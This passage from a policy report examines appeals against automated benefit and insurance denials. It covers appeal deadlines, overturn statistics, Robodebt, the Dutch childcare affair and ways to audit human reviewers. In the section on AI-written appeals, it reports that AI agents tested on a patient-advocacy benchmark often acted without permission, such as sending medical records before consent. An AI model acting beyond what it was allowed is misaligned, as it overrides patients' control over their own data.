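| Medicaid managed care | To the plan within 60 days. It decides within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | State hearing, which the person must request within 120 days; then court | Existing care continues if the person asks within ten days of the notice or before the cut takes effect, whichever is later |
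| Food aid | To a state hearing official within 90 days. The state decides within 60 days | Court | Benefits continue if the person asks before the notice period ends, usually after ten days |

The deadline for keeping a benefit during an appeal comes much sooner than the deadline for appealing. A Medicaid patient who appeals on day 30 can still win, but she has missed the deadline for keeping her care while she waits. Keeping the benefit is also risky, because a food-aid recipient who loses the appeal must repay it, and states may let Medicaid plans recover the cost of care. Ethel Jacobs, the bedridden woman in Arkansas, lost 11 hours of care a week. At an assumed $20 an hour, she could have owed $2,860 if she had kept those hours through a 13-week appeal and lost.

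Medicare Advantage patients whose nursing-home coverage is ending can use a separate, faster process to appeal to an independent reviewer. They normally get two days' notice and must appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends. Coverage still stops on the date in the notice unless the reviewer reverses the decision, so a patient who stays and loses the appeal pays for the extra days.

Courts are a weaker check on employer plans than they appear. If the plan's documents give its administrator discretion, a judge usually considers only whether the decision was reasonable, and looks mainly at the record the plan compiled. A patient who leaves a surgeon's letter out of her internal appeal may therefore be unable to introduce it in court.

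### What makes a reviewer independent

The Labor Department's ERISA rules define an independent internal appeal fairly well. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must give the first decision no deference. The plan must consider everything the patient submits, including new material. If the denial was based on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional who took no part in the original decision. Rules under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) also forbid insurers to base reviewers' pay or promotion on how likely they are to support denials.

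Giving no deference to the first decision means asking what the right answer is. A reviewer who asks only whether that decision was defensible will uphold many wrong ones. If a claim form has no field for reporting a setback, for example, "no evidence of a setback" is a defensible conclusion even when the claimant had one. Seeing the full record matters as much as being new to the claim. The Cigna doctor who upheld the denial of Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test was new to the claim but had consulted only some of the patient's records.

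These rules don't specifically address software. If a new physician reviews Helen's appeal with the same recommendation at the top of the screen, that recommendation is still the main influence on the decision. Running the claim through the software again would be no better. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has reached a conclusion is therefore as useful on appeal as in the first review.

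Insurers must accept the decisions of external reviewers, but many disputes don't qualify for external review. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports that federal rules limit it to denials based on medical necessity, which made up only about 5 percent of denials in one study. If an insurer rejects Helen's sessions for an "administrative" reason, she may have no independent reviewer to appeal to.

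### The newest appeal figures

Most official American figures concern *prior authorisation*, the approval an insurer requires before treatment. The 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which also covers traditional Medicare. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analyses bills that insurers refused after treatment, under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

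| Programme, year and type of denial | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024, prior authorisation | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, standard prior authorisation, largest insurers | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025, standard prior authorisation, largest insurers | Not published | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2025, standard prior authorisation, largest insurers | Not published | 43% |
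| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024, in-network claims after treatment | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022, prior authorisation | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The drop from 80.7 to 67 percent in Medicare Advantage does not show that insurers became stricter on appeal, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's enrolment. The HealthCare.gov figure is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of appealed denials, but its counts (165,863 of 262,982) give 63 percent. The federal agency withholds very small numbers, which may account for some of the gap.

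Overturn rates vary widely by company and type of service. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51 percent. In traditional Medicare, 63.9 percent of appeals over medical equipment succeeded in 2022, compared with 22.2 percent of those over certain hospital outpatient services.

The federal health department's inspector general, cited by KFF, suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may reverse more denials because an independent reviewer automatically sees every denial they uphold. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no automatic outside medical review, and patients rarely ask for one. HealthCare.gov members took at least 5,881 claims to external review in 2024, about 4 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld. The explanation is plausible, but the programmes also cover different people and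 services, so comparing them cannot show that automatic review causes more reversals.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to read "80.7 percent overturned" as "four in five denials were wrong". Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the correct result, the denials known to be wrong make up *a* × *r* of the total. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − *a*, which could all be right or all be wrong. The true error rate therefore lies somewhere between

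*a* × *r*  and  *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

If people appeal 10 percent of denials and win 80 percent of the appeals, anywhere from 8 to 98 percent of all denials could have been wrong. The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 give almost the same range, from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. For HealthCare.gov claims, the range is about 0.1 to 99.8 percent, which is too wide to be useful.

The width of the range is the share of denials that nobody appealed, so checking some of those denials can narrow it, but a better overturn figure cannot. If 20 percent of a random sample of unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 27 percent.

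The insurers' figures don't clearly show that people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would put the true rate well below 80 percent. If they did, Kaiser members, who appealed only 1.6 percent of denials in 2024, should have picked the strongest cases, yet Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, and one company proves little. But people may also give up strong cases because they are too ill or too busy to pursue them.

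Appeal outcomes are not always correct either. As Justice Powell noted in *Mathews*, a reversal may rest on new evidence. Some "overturned" denials are only partly reversed, such as when an insurer approves two of four additional sessions. An insurer may pay a small claim because arguing costs more, and an internal reviewer may uphold a wrong denial, as in van Terheyden's case. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) repeats the allegation that appeals reversed more than 90 percent of denials linked to nH Predict. The same limits apply to that figure and to the review figures from Australian home care.

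A high overturn rate is still a good reason to look for a fault. If 80 percent of appeals succeed because clinics attach a missing note, the insurer should ask for the note before denying the claim. If they succeed because a physician reads a note that was already in the file, the first review is not working. Insurers could tell these cases apart by recording a reason for each reversal, but the federal rules do not require them to publish the reasons or even the number of appeals.

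### Why people do not appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey covered 4,589 privately insured adults of working age. About one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member, and about half of those had challenged the decision. That share is far above the 0.3 percent in the HealthCare.gov data. The HealthCare.gov figure includes every refused bill, even duplicates and paperwork errors that a clinic may fix without the patient noticing. The survey relies on refusals that people remember, and it may count a phone call as a challenge. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

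People who did not challenge a denial told the Commonwealth Fund that they thought an appeal would make no difference, weren't sure they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact. In KFF's survey, only 40 percent of insured adults believed they had the right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Marketplace members were the least likely to know, although they have to request external review themselves.

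Delay also makes people give in. Of the people who got an answer after challenging a bill, more than 60 percent had waited at least a month. Some participants in the Fund's focus groups said clinics threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime. One man in his thirties paid for his lab tests because he was busy and afraid for his credit record. Another participant, John, had surgery on both shoulders a year apart. His insurer covered physiotherapy after the first operation but not the second, so he planned to ask his physiotherapist to reword the request.

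Giving up on an appeal over a small sum can be rational. If Helen's appeal takes five hours and has a one-in-three chance of winning $240, she can expect to earn $16 an hour from it, and she has to wait for the money. The insurer bears almost none of this burden. An organisation can reduce it by accepting appeals by phone, fetching the medical record itself, and automatically sending upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

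### Robodebt

When Robodebt began, Australian welfare recipients could ask an official who had not made the decision to review it, then appeal to an independent tribunal, and then to the tribunal's second tier and the Federal Court. The tribunal identified the central fault in the scheme's method within months of the scheme's expansion, but officials kept using the method for more than two and a half years.

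The scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016, compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. Like Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, this made people who had worked only part of the year appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

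Officials had used averaging before, but they had also checked suspicious cases, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves, including payslips that were sometimes five or more years old, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The law required the department to have evidence of a debt before claiming it, but in practice the department treated anyone who could not disprove the average as owing the money, and could take it from later benefits or a tax refund. The department went from contacting about 20,000 people a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

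Some recipients had been overpaid, but averaging their annual income could not show which ones, because it does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. On this ground, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 and in later cases that the department had to prove the debt and could not do so with an average.

The department could legitimately have accepted the reasoning and stopped using averages, or appealed to the tribunal's second tier for a more authoritative ruling. Instead, it complied in the individual cases and kept sending debts calculated the same way to everyone else. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions in welfare cases, so a recipient in another city had no way to learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. An appeal would have moved the argument to the second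 tier, which did publish its decisions.

Court cases by individuals also failed at first to produce a public result. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to litigate. Deanna Amato's case produced a public result in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. The government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was not valid, because averaging alone could not establish it. Days earlier, it had stopped raising debts based solely on averaging.

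The government later calculated that it had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement of another $112 million in 2021, which came to less than $300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

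In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income was not consistent with the law. The Commission found that officials later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

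Several of its recommendations concern what an agency does after losing an appeal. Robodebt's appeal reviewers were competent and independent, but nobody had to act on what they found. The Commission wanted the department to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy questions and bring them to senior officials, and it wanted the tribunal to publish such decisions. An agency could add a deadline. If a tribunal ruled a method unlawful, the agency would have, say, 28 days to appeal or stop using it, and would suspend similar debts in the meantime.

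### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, Dutch courts upheld an error in how the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits. Parents received the benefit in advance and paid part of the childcare cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 could owe the full €12,000. Officials treated many of these families as fraudsters and refused them ordinary payment plans.

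From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check. Pi and colleagues include the model in their study of contested systems because it treated dual and foreign nationality as signs of risk. A member of staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications but did not learn why the model had selected them. The requirement to repay everything, which made a small discrepancy ruinous, came from a rule and not from the model. The model helped determine which families faced that rule, but others came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies that did not depend on it.

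Parents did appeal, but for most of the 2010s the highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required the tax authority to reclaim the full amount. Lower courts largely followed. In October 2019 the division ruled that the authority could take proportionality into account and reclaim only part. The legislation had not changed, so the strict reading had never been the only possible one. Both the division and the lower courts later published reviews of their own conduct, and the division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

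A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The committee criticised ministers, parliament, officials and judges, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

A new judge who did not defer to the tax authority on the facts could still have ordered a family to repay everything, because the fault lay in how the courts read the law. An independent reviewer who applies the same harsh rule will confirm the result. An appeal body should therefore be able to report that a rule produces absurd results, even when it feels bound to apply it, and someone with the power to change the rule should have to respond to the report.

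The overturn rate would also have misled anyone monitoring it. When courts uphold nearly every decision, the rate is low, and managers could take that as a sign that the system works well. Failed appeals in the Dutch system seemed to vindicate the tax authority, whereas the department running Robodebt ignored appeals that people had won.

### The case of Mr D

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a smaller Australian case, in which an automated decision undid an appeal that a man it calls Mr D had already won. The case concerned a visa rather than a benefit, but losing the visa left his family without its only income.

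The Department of Home Affairs refused Mr D's application for a protection visa. He appealed to the tribunal, and its General Division overturned the refusal and sent the application back to the department. Three months later, another division dealt with his wife's application and noted that it had no jurisdiction over his because the General Division had already decided it. A department record showed that the second division had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. The software treated the entry as an invalid appeal and in October 2023 automatically cancelled the bridging visa that allowed him to stay and work.

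His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told him to apply for a new visa, when they could have compared the decision with the record and reversed the cancellation. The department rejected his first application, wrongly saying that he had no live visa case, and his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, it told him that a decision on an application could not be reviewed and that he should stop making more complaints. The third application succeeded, but by then the family had gone more than two months without income.

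The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had all the information it needed and did not check it. The department also had not apologised to Mr D or told him that he could claim compensation. It accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including an apology and a review of why the correction took so long.

Mr D had a lawyer and the right document, and he kept trying, but he had no one with both the duty and the authority to open the record. Staff assessed each new application against the conditions for a visa, and the unlawful cancellation was one of the facts they used. An agency needs a separate route for claims that its system holds a wrong fact. An employee handling these claims should compare the entry with its source document within a day or two and be able to undo everything the software did because of a wrong entry.

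### How organisations deflect challenges

Other organisations have also settled individual cases while defending the method, as Robodebt's officials did. Pi and colleagues sort organisations' responses in the 43 disputes they studied into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who can bring a challenge and where, defending the algorithm as the best choice, keeping its workings secret, and making small concessions while delaying.

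Most of these appeared in the Arkansas care-hours dispute. State officials correctly pointed out that some people had gained hours, but nearly half had lost them. They described the algorithm as much more objective than the nurses it replaced. They argued that recipients had to finish the state's own appeals before going to court, an argument the state supreme court rejected. They also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the whole system.

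Requiring people to finish internal appeals before going to court is often sensible, because it lets an agency fix simple mistakes cheaply and gives the court a fuller record. But an internal reviewer in Arkansas could at most have changed one person's hours. If the complaint is that the formula itself is unlawful, sending each of 4,000 people through an appeal that cannot change the formula only causes delay.

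Some of the other defences can also be right. UnitedHealth responds to the claims about nH Predict by saying the tool is advisory, and Pi and colleagues accept that blaming human operators is sometimes valid. The way to test such a defence is to ask for the records that would support it. A company that says its physicians make the decisions should be able to show how often those physicians depart from the tool's forecast.

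Four of the disputes ended within the year they began, including those over England's algorithmic school grades in 2020 and Stanford's distribution of Covid vaccines. In these cases the harm was immediate, people could see which decision had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative ready. In the Idaho budget case, the state had no such alternative and had still not finished replacing its formula after fourteen years. An agency that keeps a working manual process can switch off a faulty tool when it loses an appeal, while an agency without one may ask the court for more time even if it is willing to change.

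### Appeals written with AI

Language models make appeals much cheaper to write. Claimable, which launched in 2024, charges patients $50 for a letter that combines medical and legal arguments, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that the company covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and restricts its software to a checked collection of studies, laws and past appeals to prevent invented citations. The nonprofit Counterforce Health writes letters for free. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes several more tools, for doctors as well as patients.

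Claimable reports that about three in four of its users win their appeals. This is weak evidence that AI improves an appeal. Claimable chooses which conditions to cover, and a person who pays $50 for help probably has a decent case, yet Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded about as often in 2024 without that selection. Comparing similar patients who did and did not get help would show how much the letter adds. The service may matter more because it gets people to appeal at all. If 100 people who would have accepted a denial appeal instead and 75 succeed, 75 more patients get treatment, even if a letter written without AI would have worked equally well.

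Writing the letter is also the part of an appeal that models do best. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 invented requests for approval, which need arguments similar to those in appeals. All three averaged above 97 percent on a scoring checklist and invented no clinical facts. The letters lacked six kinds of administrative content, which software would have to fetch from other records.

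Handling a whole case is much harder. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate had helped a patient get care. The model had to work out whom to contact, obtain the patient's consent and gather evidence before acting. Across 1,974 runs of 14 models, 46.7 percent reached the required outcome, but only 33.8 percent did so without breaking a rule. The most common violation in otherwise successful runs was acting without permission, such as sending medical records before the patient had agreed.

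Claude Opus 5 did best, reaching the outcome in 81.6 percent of its runs and doing so properly in 52.5 percent. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two other models a correct sequence of steps, the models' valid success rates rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent and from 44 to 97.2 percent. They could follow a procedure but struggled to discover it. An insurer that prints the exact steps, contacts and documents in its denial letters would therefore help a patient's software as much as the patient.

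In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. The collection includes only surges already linked to AI, so it cannot show how much AI contributed, and the paper does not claim that it can.

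In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. People in England and Wales filed 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the court suspects people without lawyers are using AI to write their claims. It also notes that the increase is less stark compared with the mid-2010s, before such tools existed.

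A rise in appeals may come from people with good cases, since so few of them appealed before. But an overloaded tribunal may not have time to tell strong cases from weak ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to turn first to fees, limits on submissions and requirements to appear in person, because these work fastest. All three keep out people with little money or poor health as well as weak claims. Hiring staff or simplifying the process takes longer but does not exclude these people.

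American health insurers have said more about their own use of AI than about their patients' use of it. Their trade association, AHIP, told Becker's in *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'* that plans do not deny requests solely on an algorithm's decision and that a licensed clinician reviews any denial with a clinical element. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor interviewed in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, fears that insurers could use AI to predict which patients will not appeal or will not live long enough to do so. She did not accuse any particular insurer of doing this. A regulator could check whether denial rates are higher among patients whose past records suggest they would not appeal.

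Insurers can afford many more appeals than they now receive. If Medicare Advantage members had appealed 30 percent of their 4.1 million denials in 2024 instead of 11.5 percent, plans would have had about 760,000 more appeals to decide. If each took an hour, they would occupy about 380 full-time clinicians across the industry. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reviews would cost $152 million, or less than $5 for each of the 33 million members.

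Many of those appeals would also stem from the same few faults. Suppose 500 patients in one month enclose a surgeon's letter that the claims software could not read. The insurer can pay physicians to decide those 500 appeals and another 500 the next month, or it can convert scanned letters to text and reopen every denial made without anyone reading the letter.

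## Testing the safeguards as a whole

An insurer might learn from 500 appeals that its software cannot read scanned letters, but still not know how many other wrong denials got past its reviewers and went to people who never appealed. To estimate that number, it has to follow errors through all the safeguards at once.

### How many errors survive the chain

Suppose an insurer's software proposes 100,000 denials in a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 percent of the wrong ones, so 8,000 people receive a wrong denial. One in ten of those people appeals, and 80 percent of them win. Appeals therefore correct 640 denials and leave 7,360 wrong ones in place.

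If *W* is the number of wrong proposals, *c* the share that reviewers catch, *a* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, the number left is

*W* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a* × *s*)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Caught at review | Corrected on appeal | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 640 | 7,360 |
| Reviewers catch 60 percent | 6,000 | 320 | 3,680 |
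| Twice as many people appeal | 2,000 | 1,280 | 6,720 |
| Every wrongly denied person who appeals wins | 2,000 | 800 | 7,200 |
| The software makes half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 320 | 3,680 |

Better review helps far more than better appeals because reviewers see all 10,000 errors, while appeal staff see only 800. If reviewers still caught only 20 percent, about two-thirds of the wrongly denied would have to appeal to reduce the number of uncorrected errors to 3,680. Halving the software's mistakes achieves as much as tripling the reviewers' catch rate.

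The insurer's managers might notice nothing wrong. They would see reviewers overriding 2 percent of proposals. If one in ten of the 90,000 correctly denied people also appealed and all lost, the overturn rate would be 640 out of 9,800, or 6.5 percent. If none of those people appealed, the rate would be 80 percent. In both cases, 7,360 errors would remain uncorrected.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct denial and that people with large and small losses are equally likely to appeal. Its most doubtful assumption is that the safeguards fail independently, so that an error the reviewer missed is as easy to correct on appeal as any other.

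### Why safeguards fail together

Suppose the insurer trains its reviewers until they catch 60 percent of errors, then has a second, equally good reviewer check every case. If the two miss errors independently, the first misses 4,000 of the 10,000 errors and the second misses 1,600 of those. But if both read the same summary, and it omits the decisive fact in those 4,000 cases, the second reviewer doubles the cost of review without catching any of the remaining errors.

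A shared vendor can spread one fault across competing companies. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), an HHS Office of Inspector General review of 19 insurers, found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of all the requests these insurers received for admission to skilled nursing facilities. If naviHealth trained its staff badly, a patient who switched insurers might get the same wrong decision.

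A savings target can push every check in the same direction. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a research group that defends food aid and similar programmes, points out that the US government penalises states that make too many payment errors in food aid, but does not count wrongly refusing an eligible family as a payment error. It reports that some states have tried to reduce their errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. In such a state, the caseworker, the supervisor and the quality checker all have more reason to worry about a wrong payment than about a wrong refusal.

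Sometimes a system does harm even though every part works as its designers intended. With Missouri's interview line, for example, the phone system and the 30-day limit both worked as programmed. De Troya and colleagues studied the Dutch city's welfare tool using a method from aviation and energy safety that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, instead of looking only for a broken part.

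An error can also create further errors, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls a "cross-layer cascade". In Australia, an incomplete tribunal entry led software to cancel Mr D's visa, and staff then relied on the cancellation to reject his new applications.

Two checks can also catch more errors together than they would if they failed independently, provided the second uses information the first did not have. Australia's unemployment system gives an idea of how much this information can add. Private employment providers record jobseekers' failures to meet their obligations, and an official at Services Australia talks to the person before imposing a penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that officials rejected 27 percent of the 18,170 failures they investigated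 between April 2022 and July 2024, most often because a medical condition had prevented the person from complying or the person had misunderstood the requirement. In a separate check over three months in 2024, officials found that 51 percent of 3,820 jobseekers could not meet the plans their providers had set. In 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before.

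An insurer that can afford a second check should have someone phone the patient or the clinic, because another person looking at the same screen will probably miss the same things.

### Measures that expose an empty safeguard

An organisation can calculate most of these measures from records it already keeps.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody could have read the files, as in the sum that gave Cigna's doctors 100 hours for 300,000 denials | That a reviewer who spent ten minutes was reading |
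| Share of files opened | That reviewers decided without looking at the evidence | Whether they understood it, or whether the file was complete |
| Override rate | That staff can depart from the software and sometimes do | Whether a low rate reflects good software or inattentive staff |
| Agreement with the software, by reviewer | Who approves almost everything, provided cases reach reviewers at random | Which reviewers are right |
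| Appeal and overturn rates, by group | Which groups rarely appeal, and which win unusually often | How many unappealed denials were wrong |

Comparing groups often reveals the most urgent questions. In the Inspector General's review, insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11 percent of requests from everyone else. Nursing home residents may ask more often for care they do not need, or insurers may wrongly assume that they already get enough. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 16 percent of those using Australia's main employment service but 46 percent of those whose payments the government unlawfully cancelled. These comparisons do not establish the cause of either difference, but an auditor can use them to decide which files to read first.

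Measurements are useful only if someone acts on them. The Ombudsman could not establish how the employment department used its figures on overturned provider decisions, even though the department's own desk reviews were removing almost one in five of the failures providers recorded.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is hard to interpret because it combines two unknowns. If reviewers override only wrong proposals, it equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the example, 10 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 20 percent of those, so the override rate is 2 percent. A second insurer would have the same rate if its software were wrong 2 percent of the time and its reviewers caught every error. The first insurer would send out 8,000 wrong denials per 100,000 proposals, and the second would send out none.

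An auditor who knows the override rate can measure either the share of errors that reviewers catch or the share of proposals that are wrong, and then calculate the other. If a test shows that reviewers catch 20 percent of errors, an override rate of 2 percent implies that about 10 percent of the proposals are wrong. If an independent review finds that only 2 percent are wrong, the same override rate implies that reviewers catch nearly all of them. Both calculations assume that reviewers override only wrong proposals, so the auditor should also read a sample of the overrides to check.

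Override rates from routine work provide some evidence without a special test. When an update makes the software worse, attentive reviewers should start to override it more often, much as staff at the Allegheny County hotline resisted scores that a technical fault had corrupted. Rates can also be compared between reviewers if cases are allocated randomly. If one reviewer overrides 6 percent of 2,000 such cases and a colleague overrides 0.2 percent, differences between the cases cannot plausibly explain the gap. The colleague isn't necessarily at fault, since the first reviewer may be too generous.

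### Three active tests

**Planted errors.** The auditor takes old cases in which payment was clearly right, changes the identifying details, attaches a recommendation to deny, and puts the cases into reviewers' normal queues. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The claims system must intercept each planted case before a letter goes out.

If reviewers catch none of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably below about 5 percent, because at a 5 percent rate they would miss all 60 with a probability of only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. If they catch 12 of the 60, their true rate probably lies between about 12 and 32 percent, which is a wide range but rules out the idea that they catch most errors. At five minutes a case, the test takes five hours of reviewers' time. Spread over 20 reviewers, 60 cases is about three each, too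 few to judge any one reviewer, so managers should not use the result to discipline individuals.

The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were much better at spotting typing mistakes than misapplied rules, so a test full of wrong dates would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The auditor should also plant some correct denials, because a reviewer who overrode half of all denials at random would still catch about half of the errors. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

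Insurers and benefit agencies do not appear to have published results from tests of this kind on their own reviewers. The closest official advice is in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies. Its checklist covers whether an agency runs "known outcome" tests, in which staff enter scenarios whose correct result they know, and whether the people responsible for the policy lead the tests. Such a test can find a wrong rule in the software, but it does not show whether a human reviewer would notice the error.

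In a **blind second review**, a second person decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the earlier results. The sample has to include denials that nobody appealed, because appeal figures alone are consistent with almost any error rate. It should also include approvals, or staff will learn that only denials can get them into trouble. Competent reviewers sometimes disagree, so the auditor should have two people decide some of the cases separately. If they differ on 5 percent, an apparent error rate of 6 percent may mostly reflect such disagreement.

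In **a trial period without the tool**, the organisation sends randomly chosen claims to staff who decide them unaided. Reviewers then check decisions made with and without the tool, not knowing which are which. This is the only one of the three tests that shows whether the tool improves decisions. If staff wrongly deny 10 of every 100 claims with the tool and 6 without it, reviewers would need to check about 720 claims from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Unaided staff will be slower, and the organisation has to count the extra time as well. The trial also shows whether staff can still do the work if the tool has to be switched off.

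### What recent audits found

The best-known review of sampled insurance denials dates from 2022, when the federal health department's inspector general had experts re-examine denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in 2019. According to the American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022), 13 percent of the refused requests for treatment and 18 percent of the refused payments met Medicare's coverage rules. APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association, reports that the sample contained only 250 denials of each kind and that errors came from both manual and computerised review. With 250 cases, the margin of error on the 13 percent is roughly four percentage points. Even this small sample made it possible to estimate how often insurers refused requests that met the rules, which cannot be estimated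 from appeal records, even with millions of them.

The inspector general's June 2026 report covers more requests, but the office did not re-examine sampled files in this way. In June 2024, the 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 percent when insurers decided themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. These figures cover naviHealth's admission decisions in general, so they do not show how often nH Predict was wrong.

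The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and worried about the denials nobody appealed. But when an insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to independent review, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to reverse the denial themselves, especially if they expect few people to appeal. If so, part of the overturn rate may reflect insurers' tactics rather than the quality of their first decisions. A blind review of the other 82 percent would help settle this. The inspector general instead asked Medicare's administrators to collect data on every request, including the contractor's name, and to investigate the causes. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected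 the recommendations on nursing-facility denials.

American food aid has the most regular audit of adverse determinations. Each year, quality-control staff review cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5 percent of these cases had at least one error in the 2023 financial year, up from 23 percent in 2016. The measure includes late decisions and unclear notices, so it does not mean that nearly half of the households should have received benefits. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases.

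The national figure was 43.8 percent in 2024, with states ranging from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). New Mexico, at 54 percent, has since set a target of 1 percent (New Mexico Health Care Authority, *SNAP Performance Report*).

Missouri's audited error rate was 22 percent, about half the national rate, in the same year that a federal court found its interview system unlawful. One likely reason is that a case file shows a missed interview and a letter about it, but not the twenty calls the applicant made, so auditors who read only the file can miss the same facts that were missed in the original decision.

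Deloitte's review of Australia's unemployment penalties tested the software rather than a sample of people. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte compared the system with the department's policies and business rules from December 2024 to June 2025. This kind of audit can show that a system is unreliable, as Deloitte's did, but not how many people lost money they were owed.

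Caputo's proposed "deference to audit" would give agencies a reason to pay for such work. American courts would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead check whether it had tested its AI against set standards of accuracy and fairness. One evaluation could then support thousands of decisions. But an agency could choose a test it was sure to pass, so courts would need to ask whether the audit included unappealed denials and evidence from outside the file.

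### When to stop a system

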